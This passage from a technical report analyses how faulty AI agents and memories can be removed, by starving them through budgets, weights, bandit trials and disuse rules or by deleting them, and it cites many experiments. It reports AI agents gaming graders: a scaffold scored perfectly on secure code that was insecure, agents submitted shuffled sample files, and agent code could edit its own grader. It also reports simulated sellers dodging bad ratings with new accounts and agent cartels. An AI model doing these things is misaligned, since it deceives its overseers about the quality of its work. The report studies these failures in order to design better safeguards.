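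When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut each other until they were selling below cost. Over three runs, 13 of the 15 firms (87%) went bankrupt. In most runs this left one firm in control of the market, and prices ended up at 3.42 times cost. GPT-5.4 had a similar result, with 67% of firms bankrupt and prices at 3.69 times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, no firm went bankrupt and prices settled at 1.94 times cost. The market rules were the same for all three models, so the outcome depended heavily on how the models behaved. Newer models have since replaced all three.

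The firms whose cash lasted longest in a price war survived, and their customers were worse off as a result. A rule that copies the wealthiest agent, like the one in *Diagon*, would have produced more of these firms.

Karten and colleagues wrote a prompt that told firms to keep their prices above cost whatever their rivals did. When all five Gemini firms used it and shoppers compared three firms, the bankruptcy rate dropped to 7%. When shoppers compared all five, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even with that prompt.

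Firms competing for customers are only a rough analogy for components of one AI system. The simulation also let no new firms in, whereas Economy of Minds lets newcomers enter and outbid incumbents, which should make a monopoly harder to keep.

A second experiment by Karten and colleagues shows how a seller can get around loss triggers. In a simulated used-car market, one fraudulent seller ran several accounts and advertised poor cars as good ones. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the seller dropped it and opened a new one, which started at 0.8. Buyers avoided most of the fraud. Even when 9 of the 12 accounts were fraudulent, those accounts took only 10% to 17% of the revenue. But bad ratings never put the seller out of business. A budget has the same weakness if a bankrupt agent can come back under a new name with a new starting balance.

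### Faults that earn reward

The main objection to retiring agents by budget, raised in Baum and Durdanovic's account of classifier systems, is that harm doesn't bankrupt an agent unless it reduces the agent's balance. The problem is worse when the harm raises the agent's score, because the balance then grows.

Suppose the answerer in the earlier example finds a way to make the grader accept wrong answers. It then earns 8 on every task, so its balance goes from 10 to 12 and then to 14. It soon becomes the richest agent, and the system starts making altered copies of it. The planner and the executor also do well, because the answerer keeps paying for their work.

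The theory behind Economy of Minds is consistent with this. Qi and colleagues prove that the market eventually removes every "malicious" agent, but they define this as an agent that bids more than it can expect to earn, by at least some fixed margin, wherever it can act. An agent that leaks customer data but scores well does not meet this definition.

They also prove that an agent whose expected earnings exceed its bid has a positive chance of never going bankrupt. Leaving out rent, that chance is at least

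1 − *e*^(−*λW*)

where *W* is the agent's wealth before it first wins an auction in a given situation and *λ* is a positive number that depends on its pattern of gains and losses. With *λ* at 0.1, an agent with 10 units has at least a 63% chance of surviving forever, and one with 30 units at least 95%. This is reassuring for good agents, which can survive some bad luck, but it applies equally to an agent that earns its money by fooling the grader.

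Agents in a group can also protect each other. Payments within the group cancel out, so it can survive as long as it takes in at least as much from outside as it pays out. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a cartel may persist or even become a monopoly.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a real case in which a faulty version of an agent scored well. Its system repeatedly rewrites an agent's scaffold and decides whether to keep each new version. In one setup, the model proposing changes could read the grader's raw error messages, and the system accepted any version that passed at least as many functional tests as its parent. The winning version got a perfect score for writing secure code, but when the researchers inspected the code, they found it was not secure. The paper attributes the failure to accepting versions based on their scores on the same tasks the system was trying to improve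 on.

*Harmony Harness* has no budgets, so it is indirect evidence about markets, but any system that selects by score can have this problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, warns that variants that best exploit a scoring flaw survive in the greatest numbers and pass the exploit to their descendants. It also warns that selection removes variants whose safety measures slow them down. In a market with rent, an agent that only checks for data leaks would go bankrupt unless someone paid it to check.

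### Better rewards, fines and audits

Designers can respond by improving the rewards, fining bad behaviour or auditing the agents. The evidence on all three comes from systems that train or select agents by score but don't give them budgets.

An operator can improve rewards by keeping some tests hidden and rewarding only the results on those. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, did this with an agent that rewrites its own code. Each version worked on a set of tasks with visible scores, and the system then used hidden data to choose between versions. Over eight days, the system produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

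The researchers then measured reward hacking, which here means raising a visible score without a matching gain in real use. They used a different kind of task, writing fast code for graphics chips. The original agent did this in 21 of 38 cases (55%) and the final one in 12 (32%). No comparison run selected versions on visible scores, so the hidden data may not have caused the drop. The final agent's 12 cases occurred even though its prompts reminded the model that hidden data would decide its score.

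The final agent also included a patch for a scoring script that had been failing every test case whenever one failed. The patch made the scoring fairer, but it also shows that the agent's code could change how the grader ran. *Harmony Harness* points out that an agent with that access can raise its own score by editing the grader.

**Fines.** A fine makes a fault cost something, provided that someone detects it. In the earlier example, the cheating answerer gains 2 per task after rent. When an inspector catches it, it gets no reward and loses its bid and rent, 6 in total, plus the fine. If *p* is the chance of being caught, cheating loses money on average only if

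fine > 2(1 − *p*)/*p* − 6

At a detection rate of 25%, cheating just breaks even with no fine. To make cheating unprofitable, the fine has to be more than 12 units at a 10% detection rate and more than 32 at 5%. An agent with 12 units can't pay 32, so the fine bankrupts it. A fine that large amounts to explicit deletion, because a single finding is enough to remove an agent, and a false alarm would remove a good one.

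*Frontis-MA1* (2026) used a penalty while training a model to do machine-learning engineering. On hard tasks, some models had learned to submit a randomly shuffled copy of the sample submission. The researchers had another model, o3-mini, read the code before it ran. If o3-mini detected a trick, the code did not run and the model being trained got a reward of −0.5. A model therefore gains nothing from tricks that o3-mini recognises, but it can still earn reward from any that o3-mini misses.

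An audit looks at how a component got its score. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) tested one on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Coding agents wrote programs to solve it, and new programs built on the best earlier ones. In the audited runs, a separate agent read each program and excluded any that exploited the scoring, so that no later program could build on them.

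Without the audit, the top score with the stronger model, GPT-5.2-Codex, was above 10 billion, while the best real solutions score about 2.636. The audit excluded 7.8% of programs in one setup and 16.6% in another. When the researchers instead discarded every score above 3, the best remaining score was 2.63599, and the best valid score with the audit was no higher. This limit worked as well as the audit on this problem because an impossible score is easy to recognise. An audit should be more useful where a fault produces a believable score, but this experiment did not test that.

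Audits also use up part of the token budget. With a weaker model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the audit found no exploits, and the best score was slightly lower in both setups. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each setup only twice, so that difference could be chance.

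## How long each method takes

A faulty component does harm until it is removed, so the choice between starvation and deletion depends partly on how fast each method works. For many starvation rules, simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long correction takes. The figures in the worked examples are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

### Budgets

In a market like Economy of Minds, where agents pay to act and also pay rent, a faulty agent leaves when its balance runs out. Let *W* be its balance when the fault begins, *r* the rent per episode (one task), *q* the share of episodes in which it acts and *d* its average net loss per action. It loses *r* + *qd* per episode on average, so

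episodes until exit ≈ *W* / (*r* + *qd*)

With *W* = 10, *r* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, the agent loses 0.6 per episode and leaves after about 17 episodes, give or take three or four. If it had built up a balance of 100 before the fault began, it would last about 167 episodes. The extra 150 episodes are entrenchment, because the agent's work is equally bad in both cases and only its wealth differs.

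The poorer agent takes about 8 faulty actions before it leaves, and the richer one takes about 83. Neither can take many more than *W*/*d* actions, however often it acts, which limits the harm it can do. If the poorer agent acted in only a tenth of episodes, it would last 50 episodes but take only 5 faulty actions.

Higher rent removes agents faster. Ten times the rent would remove the poorer agent in about 7 episodes, but good agents have to pay it too. A specialist that earns 2 per action and acts in one episode out of ten averages 0.2 per episode, which covers a rent of 0.1. At a rent of 1, it loses 0.8 per episode, so a balance of 10 lasts about 13 episodes. Qi and colleagues tried ten times the rent in their maths market. The best run scored 10 points lower, but the mean was only about 2 points lower, so this is weak evidence that high rent removes useful agents.

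The formula gives no exit time for an agent that makes money on average. Suppose an agent acts in every episode, gains 0.2 in 99% of them and loses 5 in the other 1%. After rent it makes about 0.05 per episode (0.198 − 0.05 − 0.1). Over 1,000 episodes it fails about ten times and ends up about 48 richer. A run of early failures could still bankrupt it, but under the survival bound that Qi and colleagues prove, with rent added, the chance of that is at most 10% for a starting balance of 10 and practically zero for a balance of 100.

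This is a problem if 5 is the wrong charge for a failure. If a failure actually costs 5, the agent is worth keeping and trying to repair. If it costs 100, the agent loses the operator about 0.8 per episode while its own balance keeps growing. That balance would shrink only if the charge were above 9.8.

### Weights

Some systems use all their components at once and give more weight to those with better results. The simplest rule of this kind, the Halving algorithm, is closer to deletion. It predicts by majority vote among a set of "experts" (any sources of predictions) and drops each expert at its first mistake (Warmuth, 2006, *Online Learning and Bregman Divergences*). The algorithm makes at most nine mistakes if one of 1,000 experts is always right, but it can drop every expert if none is.

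The alternative is to multiply an expert's weight by a factor below 1 each time that expert is wrong. With a factor of about 0.37, Warmuth's bound limits mistakes to 2.63 times the best expert's number, plus about 18 for a pool of 1,000. This guarantee is weaker than a limit of nine mistakes, but it holds even when every expert is sometimes wrong, as nearly all AI components are.

Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, extended this idea to any loss between 0 and 1. After each round, their algorithm, Hedge, updates every weight *w* according to that component's loss *ℓ*:

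new *w* = *w* × *e*^(−*ηℓ*)

The learning rate *η* sets how much each loss reduces a component's weight, and a component's share is its weight divided by the total. If there are two components, the learning rate is 0.1, and the faulty component's loss is 0.5 higher than the other's in every round, the ratio of its weight to the other's falls by about 5% a round. Starting from equal weights, the faulty component's share falls to 1% after ln(99)/0.05 ≈ 92 rounds. If its weight starts at 1,000 times the other's, this takes about 230 rounds, including about 138 for the weights to become equal.

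A thousandfold lead in weight makes the exit take two and a half times as long here, while a thousandfold larger budget would make it take a thousand times as long. Weights can still entrench a component, though, because leads in weight grow exponentially. A component that does better than its rival by 0.5 a round builds a 1,000-to-1 lead in 138 rounds. If it does so for 1,000 rounds and then becomes worse by the same amount, it takes another 1,000 rounds to fall back to equal weight. A higher learning rate doesn't shorten this, because the lead grows faster as well as shrinking faster. Under this rule, a build skill that worked well for six months could need about six months of bad builds to lose its advantage.

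Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, addressed this problem, in which the best component changes over time. Their remedy is now known as the fixed-share rule. After the update for losses, every component gives up a small fraction *α* of its share. In a common version, the rule then divides what it has collected equally among all *N* components:

new share = (1 − *α*) × share after losses + *α*/*N*

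No share can fall below *α*/*N*, so a component that was bad for a long time doesn't have to recover from a share near zero. With *α* at 0.001 and the other numbers as before, the worse of two components settles at a share of about 1%. If the better one then breaks after 1,000 or 10,000 good rounds, the other overtakes it in about 80 rounds either way.

However, a faulty component keeps its 1% share for as long as it stays in the pool. Raising *α* to 0.01 shortens the reversal to about 35 rounds but leaves the worse component with about 9%. Because fixed share never starves a component completely, the operator has to add a cutoff to retire it fully, and then the component can't come back by itself.

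Herbster and Warmuth compared their method with the best sequence of experts chosen in hindsight. If the best of *N* experts changes *k* times in *T* rounds, the extra loss is of the order of *k* log *N* + *k* log(*T*/*k*), so a larger pool adds only slightly to the loss from each change. But the minimum share shrinks as the pool grows, as in the version for growing pools in *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (2011). At the rates above, increasing the pool from 100 components to 10,000 would add roughly 90 rounds to a reversal.

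Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, simulated 20,000 experts over 1,400 rounds, with a different expert becoming the best every 200 rounds. Plain exponential weighting settled on the expert that was best at the start, and did about as badly as a typical expert whenever another was best. Fixed share recovered after every change, even though the minimum share was only about two in ten million. The researchers had set *α* to its ideal value for the number of changes, which an operator would not know in advance.

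Fixed share can do worse than plain weighting. In one reported case, one expert was best for 200 rounds at a time and another for only 50, which was too short for the second to gain enough weight. This kind of rule will miss a fault that comes and goes faster than the weights can adjust.

Discounting old results is another way to limit entrenchment. *Market Regime Council for Dynamic Credit Assignment in Multi-Agent LLM Decision Systems* (Pei, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines three language-model agents that trade cryptocurrencies. The system discounts past returns with a decay period of 252 days. If an agent with a long, steady record of gains started to make equally large losses, its weighted average return would stay positive for about 175 days, which is a long time to keep trusting a broken agent. The system also has a faster adjustment based on the market's last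 30 days, and it gives no weight to an agent whose estimated contribution is negative. That agent keeps producing portfolios, so it can regain weight if its estimate recovers.

### Trials

Hedge and fixed share require data on how every component performed or would have performed in every round, including those with almost no weight. A trading system can calculate what an unused portfolio would have earned. A coding agent usually gets results only for the skills it used, so it has to use a doubtful skill on real jobs to learn more about it. Researchers call this the multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler choosing among slot machines.

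One well-known solution is UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced. For every option it calculates

average result + √(2 ln *n* / *m*)

where *n* is the number of jobs so far and *m* is the number that used this option. It then picks the option with the highest total. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks each time UCB1 uses the option and grows slowly while it uses others. A bad option therefore always gets another try eventually.

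Suppose one skill succeeds on 90% of jobs and another on 70%. After 10,000 jobs, UCB1 has used the worse skill about 310 times and is trying it roughly once every 120 jobs. After a million jobs, it has used the worse skill about 660 times and is trying it about once every 16,000 jobs. Auer and colleagues prove that the expected number of uses of the worse skill is at most about 8 ln *n* / Δ², where *n* is the number of jobs and Δ is the gap between the two success rates. For 10,000 jobs and a gap of 0.2, that limit is about 1,850, well above the likely 310.

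Successive elimination removes bad options for good. In the version by Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit*, the algorithm tries all the remaining options equally often. After *t* tries of each, it drops any option whose average trails the leader's by at least

2√(ln(*cNt*²/*δ*) / *t*)

Here *N* is the number of options, *δ* is the accepted chance of an error and *c* is a constant above 4. With *c* at 5 and a 5% chance of error, it takes about 2,050 tries of each skill to separate success rates of 90% and 70%. Halving the gap raises this to about 9,400. With the original gap, cutting the chance of error to 0.1% raises the number only to about 2,500, so extra certainty takes far fewer additional tries than detecting a smaller fault.

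An operator who wants the chance of error to be about one in *T*, where *T* is the total number of jobs, needs on the order of log *T* / Δ² tries, as with UCB1. *Adversarially Batched Online Learning* (2026) analyses a recent version of successive elimination and reports the same dependence on log *T* and the squared gap.

The constants still matter. In the example, successive elimination uses the worse skill about 2,050 times before dropping it, while UCB1 uses it about 660 times in a million jobs. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) likewise notes that successive elimination loses somewhat more than UCB, and that the version it describes must know *T* in advance. When each failure does little harm and conditions stay the same, keeping a bad skill but rarely using it can do less total harm than testing it thoroughly and then deleting it. But if a single use could wipe a database, even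 one try in 16,000 jobs may be too many.

These guarantees assume that each option's average result stays the same. Suppose the better skill breaks after 10,000 jobs, and its success rate drops from 90% to 50%. By then UCB1 has used it about 9,700 times, so its recorded average would need about 9,700 more uses to fall to 70%. UCB1 starts sending most jobs to the other skill sooner, after roughly 5,000 more uses of the broken one. Successive elimination has already dropped the other skill, so it keeps using the broken one indefinitely.

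The opposite change, in which someone fixes the rejected skill, causes similar trouble. UCB1 will try the skill again, but a few successes barely move an average based on 310 results. Successive elimination never tries it again. A system that deletes components based on trials therefore needs a way to revisit its decisions, such as keeping a copy and repeating the test after a model upgrade or software release. UCB1 can adapt faster if it gives old results less weight, as TrackRL does with its comparisons, but it then tries bad skills more often.

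### When deletion is worth it

Operators who suspect a component can wait for a budget to remove it or investigate and delete it. Let *h* be the harm per faulty use, *p* the chance that the suspect is actually good and *G* the cost of losing a good component. If starvation takes *S* faulty uses and deletion takes *D*, including the delay before anyone notices the fault, the expected costs are:

starvation: (1 − *p*) × *h* × *S*

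deletion: (1 − *p*) × *h* × *D* + *p* × *G*

This comparison favors starvation by assuming that a good component keeps its place when starvation is used, but it also favors deletion by leaving out the time the investigation takes.

The two faulty agents from the budget example have balances of 10 and 100. Suppose each faulty use does 1 unit of harm, finding and deleting the agent takes 5 faulty uses, the suspect has a 10% chance of being good, and losing a good agent does 50 units of harm.

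| | Balance of 10 | Balance of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty uses under starvation | 8.3 | 83 |
| Expected cost of starvation | 7.5 | 75 |
| Expected cost of deletion | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Cheaper method | Starvation | Deletion |

Deletion becomes the better choice when the agent's balance is above about 12.7. The operators should be about 94% sure of the fault before they delete the poorer agent, but 39% is enough for the richer one because it would take much longer to run out of money.

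The second figure needs caution because a large balance is also evidence that the agent used to do valuable work. The suspicion may therefore be mistaken, and losing the agent may do a lot of harm. If the richer agent has a 50% chance of being good and the harm from losing it would be 100, the expected harm is about 42 with starvation and about 52 with deletion, so waiting is again better.

Serious harm favours deletion even when the agent's remaining balance is small. If each faulty use does 100 units of harm but the budget still charges only 1, the total loss is 750 from starving the poorer agent and 455 from deleting it. The agent with rare, undercharged failures may never run out of resources, so deleting it will eventually lead to a smaller loss if the system runs for long enough. Deletion is also easier to justify when a deleted component can be restored. If that lowers the loss from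 a mistake from 50 to 5, the operators need to be only 60% sure before they delete the poorer agent in the original example.

All of this depends on finding the fault within about five uses. That is realistic when a log points to the cause, as with the outdated build skill, but not when the only evidence is a somewhat lower success rate. Successive elimination needed about 2,050 tries to confirm a gap of 0.2. An agent that lost 0.2 per action would run out of money after about 25 actions with a balance of 10, or 250 with a balance of 100. The budget is faster because it relies on much weaker evidence, so it will also bankrupt some good agents that have a run of bad luck. Operators can avoid much of the delay in deletion by testing the suspected component on separate tasks, where failures use computing time but don't harm users.

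## Removing memories and skills: disuse or measured harm

The balances and costs in those examples are invented, but researchers have measured what happens when agents lose memories. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule that drops records the agent has stopped retrieving with a rule that drops records whose use tends to be followed by poor results. This is the closest anyone has come so far to directly comparing starvation with deletion.

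### Three agents and two rules

The experiment uses three agents. The health-records agent writes code to answer questions about patients' records, the driving agent plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and the intrusion-detection agent reads network data from internet-connected devices and names the type of attack. Each agent keeps records of past tasks and what it did. Before a new task, it retrieves the most similar records to use as worked examples. The health-records agent retrieves four at a time, the intrusion-detection agent three and the driving agent one.

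When an agent retrieves a past run with a similar task, its new output usually resembles the old one. Errors therefore spread in a memory that stores every run, so in the deletion tests an evaluator first decided which runs to add.

The disuse rule counts how often the agent has retrieved each record since the last check. For the health-records agent, the rule ran every 200 tasks and removed records the agent had not retrieved in that time. For the other two agents, it ran every 300 tasks and removed records retrieved at most once.

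The other rule, called history-based deletion in the paper, applies only after the agent has retrieved a record at least five times. It removes the record if the average score of the runs that used it is too low.

By the definitions above, the disuse rule is starvation. History-based deletion is harder to classify because it evaluates records one at a time, as explicit deletion does, but uses only runs that used the record. TrackRL also uses runs without the component, which gives better evidence of harm.

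Xiong and colleagues tried both rules with two evaluators. The strict evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, or each planned path with a reference path. The coarse evaluator relied on a language model's opinion, except for the health-records agent, where a run counted as good if the agent signalled that it had finished. The table gives each agent's success rate, with the final number of records in brackets.

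| Evaluator and rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no deletion | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
| Strict, disuse | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Strict, history-based | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
| Strict, both rules | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |
| Coarse, no deletion | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
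| Coarse, disuse | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
| Coarse, history-based | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
| Coarse, both rules | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |

With the strict evaluator, history-based deletion raised the success rate by 3.8 points for health records and 4.3 points for intrusion detection. The disuse rule shrank the memory by 60% to 85% but had little effect on the success rate, never lowering it by more than 1.5 points with either evaluator.

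The intrusion-detection figures are consistent with a run of 1,200 tasks that began with 100 records and, under the strict evaluator, added one for each correct answer. In such a run, history-based deletion would have removed about 160 records and the disuse rule about 690. History-based deletion gained 4.3 points, while the disuse rule lost 1.5. The difference between two runs of that length has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gain is probably real, but the loss may be chance. The driving agent's gain of 0.9 points over 2,000 test cases may also be chance.

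The two rules apply to nearly opposite sets of records. Deletion for disuse never removes a faulty record that keeps matching new tasks, just as it would not remove the outdated build skill. History-based deletion can remove only records that the agent has used several times, and those do the most damage when they are faulty.

Records that an agent ignores do little harm, which is probably why removing hundreds of them made so little difference. Reddy (2026), in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, similarly found that limiting the size of an agent's memory did not reduce the number of test tasks it solved. Agents with a memory solved 47 to 49 of 50 tasks, against 39 for an agent without one. Reddy's method for choosing what to keep did better than simple cache rules only when the incoming experience contained noise.

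### What history-based deletion removes

Most of the records that history-based deletion removed under the strict evaluator were correct solutions, since nearly all had passed the evaluator's check when the agent stored them, but they did not help with later tasks.

Xiong and colleagues compared the records that the rule removed with those that stayed. The two groups were about equally similar to new tasks, but when the agent worked from a record that was later removed, its output looked much less like the stored one. The researchers conclude that these records gave the agent little to follow and left it to rely on its own reasoning. Part of the difference may come from the rule itself, because it removes records based on wrong answers. If a stored answer is right and the new task is nearly the same, a wrong answer has to differ from the stored one.

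The limit also affects which records the rule removes. For the health-records agent with the strict evaluator, a record needed an average above 0.7 to stay, although the agent succeeded on only about 40% of tasks overall. An ordinary record would fall below that limit after enough uses, so the rule was keeping records with unusually good results, which is stricter than removing harmful ones. It still worked, perhaps because each retrieved record takes a place in the prompt that a better one could fill. For intrusion detection, the limit was 0.5, below the agent's overall success rate, so the rule came closer to picking out bad records.

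Running both rules together gave the health-records agent its best score, 42.88%, with a quarter of the records. But for the intrusion-detection agent, the combination left only 82 records and lost almost all of the gain from history-based deletion.

The preprint's formula for the combined rule is risky to copy because it seems inconsistent with the reported results. The formula multiplies the two conditions, so a record would be removed only if it failed both tests, and the memory should normally end up larger than under either rule alone. It ended up smaller in all six cases. For intrusion detection with the strict evaluator, the combined rule left 82 records, compared with 148 for disuse and 755 for history-based deletion. Those sizes fit a rule that removes a record for failing either test. The paper's version for a fixed-size memory also applies the rules one after the other.

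### When the evaluator is wrong

With the coarse evaluator, history-based deletion lowered the intrusion-detection agent's success rate from 60.67% to 53.08%, a much larger drop than chance would explain. The sizes of the memories suggest that the problem was the evaluator approving wrong answers. If this run also had 1,200 tasks and 100 starting records, the evaluator approved 983 answers when nothing was deleted, although the agent got only 728 tasks right. With history-based deletion, the agent got 637 right and the evaluator approved at least 1,015.

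The evaluator approved more answers while the agent got fewer right. The rule probably kept records that led to approved answers, even when those answers were wrong. Markets that reward agents for fooling a grader have the same problem.

A poor evaluator can also leave the rule with almost nothing to remove. The health-records agent stored 1,881 records under its coarse evaluator and 1,012 under the strict one, so it must often have signalled that it was finished after getting the answer wrong. Few records then looked bad enough to remove, even though many were. History-based deletion left 1,818 of the 1,881 in place and barely changed the success rate.

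The strict evaluator in this experiment had the answer key, which deployed agents rarely have. Some get reliable results later, for example when a security team confirms an attack or a test suite passes. Xiong and colleagues point out that such evaluations can serve as quality labels for stored memories with no extra effort, though this holds only if somebody is checking the work anyway. When a language model's evaluation was the only evidence, the disuse rule was the safer choice in these tests. It lowered each agent's score by about 1 point or less, while history-based deletion lowered the score by 3.0 points for driving and 7.6 for intrusion detection.

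These experiments used older models, and a stronger judge should make fewer mistakes. Xiong and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning the evaluator on the task. Simsek (2026), in *When to Forget*, objects to judging memories by opinion at all. Many systems give each memory a fixed importance score when they write it, while others rely on a language model's judgement or on structural rules. Simsek argues that none of these methods gives agents a sound measure of whether a memory is still worth trusting.

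### When the blame is wrong

Even with a correct evaluator, a system can attribute a failure to the wrong memory. *Let Them Sleep* (Chauhan, Revankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-pruning memory that reviews its failures after every ten tasks and whenever the failure rate jumps. Each review groups recent failures, turns each group into a short rule, and deletes the records the rule came from. The rules fade over time unless reinforced.

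On questions about long conversations, the method reached 72.8% accuracy, 7.6 points above an agent that kept everything, and its memory levelled off at about 472 entries instead of 675. It also raised the solve rate on software issues from 40.0% to 49.1%, although that result comes from a simulation calibrated to the difficulty of the issues. In both cases the deletion came with a replacement, so the gains can't be credited to deletion alone.

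The method did badly on one conversation, where the questions were so hard that the agent got 35% of them wrong anyway. Over 21 reviews, the method deleted 43% of the memory, and the agent scored 19.5 points lower than one that kept everything. Chauhan and colleagues attribute this result to their assumption that a memory involved in a failure had caused it. That assumption is fair for an outdated memory but not for a sound one used for difficult tasks.

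A fixed limit on average results has the same flaw, and more data only makes it more certain that a sound record for hard tasks will be deleted. Randomly withholding the record, as in TrackRL, would avoid this, and so would comparing its results with those of enough similar past tasks that did not use it.

Deletion can also take good information along with the bad. In another experiment, Chauhan and colleagues tested whether an agent gave up-to-date answers after facts had changed. They compared ways of filtering out old information:

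| How the system handled outdated information | Consistent answers |
|---|---|
| A language model looked for conflicts after reading the question | 92.5% |
| Removal based on correct labels of what was outdated | 88.4% |
| No filtering | 80.6% |
| Removal based on keywords | 79.5% |

The system with correct labels could identify every outdated value, but it discarded every document that contained one, including some that announced the new values. For example, a note reading "the meeting has moved from Tuesday to Thursday" contains the outdated day but is also the best evidence for the new one. Editing or splitting such a record would preserve the new value.

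### When the tasks change

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the disuse rule, which regularly removes unused records, can help keep performance steady when the work changes, a benefit the main results don't show. They sorted the test tasks into three groups of similar tasks and gave the agents one group at a time, so that the work changed abruptly. In this test, history-based deletion alone did worse than both rules together for the health-records agent.

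This evidence is thin because it rests on one agent. The driving agent did well under the same conditions by keeping every record that passed the strict evaluator. Disuse could still plausibly help, because history-based deletion averages over a record's whole life and so is slow to drop a record with a good past. If 180 of a record's first 200 uses went well, it takes 58 failures in a row to bring the average below 0.7. The disuse rule is based only on recent tasks, so it can remove a record the agent has stopped retrieving, regardless of the record's earlier successes.

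A disuse rule can also work when memory size is capped. In another test, Xiong and colleagues limited the health-records agent's memory to 100 records. After each task, the system applied the disuse rule and, if the memory was still over the limit, removed the record with the lowest average. This agent did better than one that kept only its first 100 records.

### Dropping unused skills

Tam and colleagues tested disuse as a criterion for removing skills in November 2026. Their agents attempted each research task repeatedly, saw a score after each attempt, and wrote lessons for themselves. The tasks were ten machine-learning competitions, with 100 attempts each, and 50 problems in writing fast code for graphics chips, with 50 attempts each. Every task began with an empty skill library.

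The baseline agent kept every skill it wrote. The researchers then changed one thing at a time. One change was the five-attempt disuse rule, which they call "deletion" and this report calls starvation. Merging combines a new skill with an existing one if their text similarity score is at least 0.8. Promotion turns a skill into a standing rule that appears in every later prompt. The table shows the improvement over the baseline, in competition score or code speed.

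| Task and model | Dropping unused skills | Promotion | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitions, gpt-oss-120b | 4.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Competitions, gpt-6-luna | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Competitions, gpt-6-sol | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Chip code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.8% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Chip code, gpt-6-luna | 5.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Chip code, gpt-6-sol | 4.6% | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Average | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

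Dropping unused skills did best in five of the six settings, but in the competitions it led by a fraction of a point at most. Every method beat the baseline in every setting. This is weaker evidence for managing a library in some way than it seems, because the three methods share one baseline in each setting. A baseline score that was low by chance would make all three look better than they are.

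In the competitions with gpt-oss-120b, the disuse rule left 31 skills at the end, compared with 312 in the baseline. A total of 31 is roughly what one would expect, since the model picked six or seven skills per attempt. It could therefore pick at most about 35 different skills in five attempts, and only newly written skills could survive without being picked.

gpt-6-sol consulted about half a skill per attempt, so only about three older skills could survive any stretch of five attempts. Its library must have held little except recent lessons, yet the agent did slightly better than when it kept every skill. An agent that rarely consults its library may lose very little when most of its skills are removed.

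The study doesn't show how well removing unused skills gets rid of faulty ones. It includes no rule that removes skills based on their results, and its scores don't show whether the dropped skills were bad or merely unused. Tam and colleagues note that pruning leaves the model fewer entries to choose among, which could explain the gain even if every skill was sound.

They also suggest why the alternatives gained less. Merging can blur the conditions under which a lesson applies. Promotion keeps a lesson in every prompt, even after the solution has changed and the lesson no longer fits. A disuse rule can't remove a promoted skill, because the agent no longer has to select it. The test for promotion was also weak. A skill qualified if it had contributed to at least one improvement, but contribution was measured by how often the skill was present when the agent set a new best score, so a useless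 skill could easily qualify.

The largest gain in the study came from keeping records rather than removing them. A method called folding, which reduces each past attempt to a short digest but lets the agent reopen the full record when it needs the details, improved results by 8.6% on average. Rolling the older attempts into one running summary improved results by only 0.3%. The evidence is indirect, because these are records of attempts rather than faulty components. It suggests that when a library gets crowded, moving items out of view but keeping them retrievable can work better than blending them together.

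The limit of five attempts suits an agent that improves its solution to one task step by step, but it would be a poor choice for a library that serves many kinds of work. If an agent has 300 skills and picks two per job, the average skill is used once every 150 jobs, and a limit of five would remove almost all of them.

### Forgetting by age

Some systems don't count tasks at all and let memories fade with time. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, a conceptual framework, adopt the following formula for a memory's relevance:

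relevance = *e*^(−(*t*/*η*)^*κ*)

Here *t* is the time since the last successful retrieval, *η* sets how fast the memory fades and *κ* sets the shape of the curve. The system deletes or archives the memory when its relevance falls below a threshold. When *κ* is 1, the decay is exponential, which *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses for "passive forgetting".

The shape matters most for memories that an agent needs rarely. Suppose relevance halves in the first 90 days and the threshold is 0.10. An unused memory then lasts 299 days if *κ* is 1, 164 days if it is 2, and 993 days if it is 0.5. Instructions for closing a company's annual accounts, which the agent needs every 365 days, would survive only with *κ* at 0.5.

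Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, measured the effect of a rule of this type. Their system stores conversations as a network of facts about people, events, preferences and so on. Each fact gets a score with four parts: how recently the system used it (with a half-life of 90 days), how often the system used it, how many other facts link to it, and how many conversation turns ago it was stored (with a half-life of 1,000 turns). The system removes facts that score below 0.10.

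One application of the rule removed 9.8% of 27,021 facts with little or no loss in answer quality. The answers' word overlap with the correct answers did not change. The share of answers that a language model judged correct fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, or eight questions out of 500, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6.

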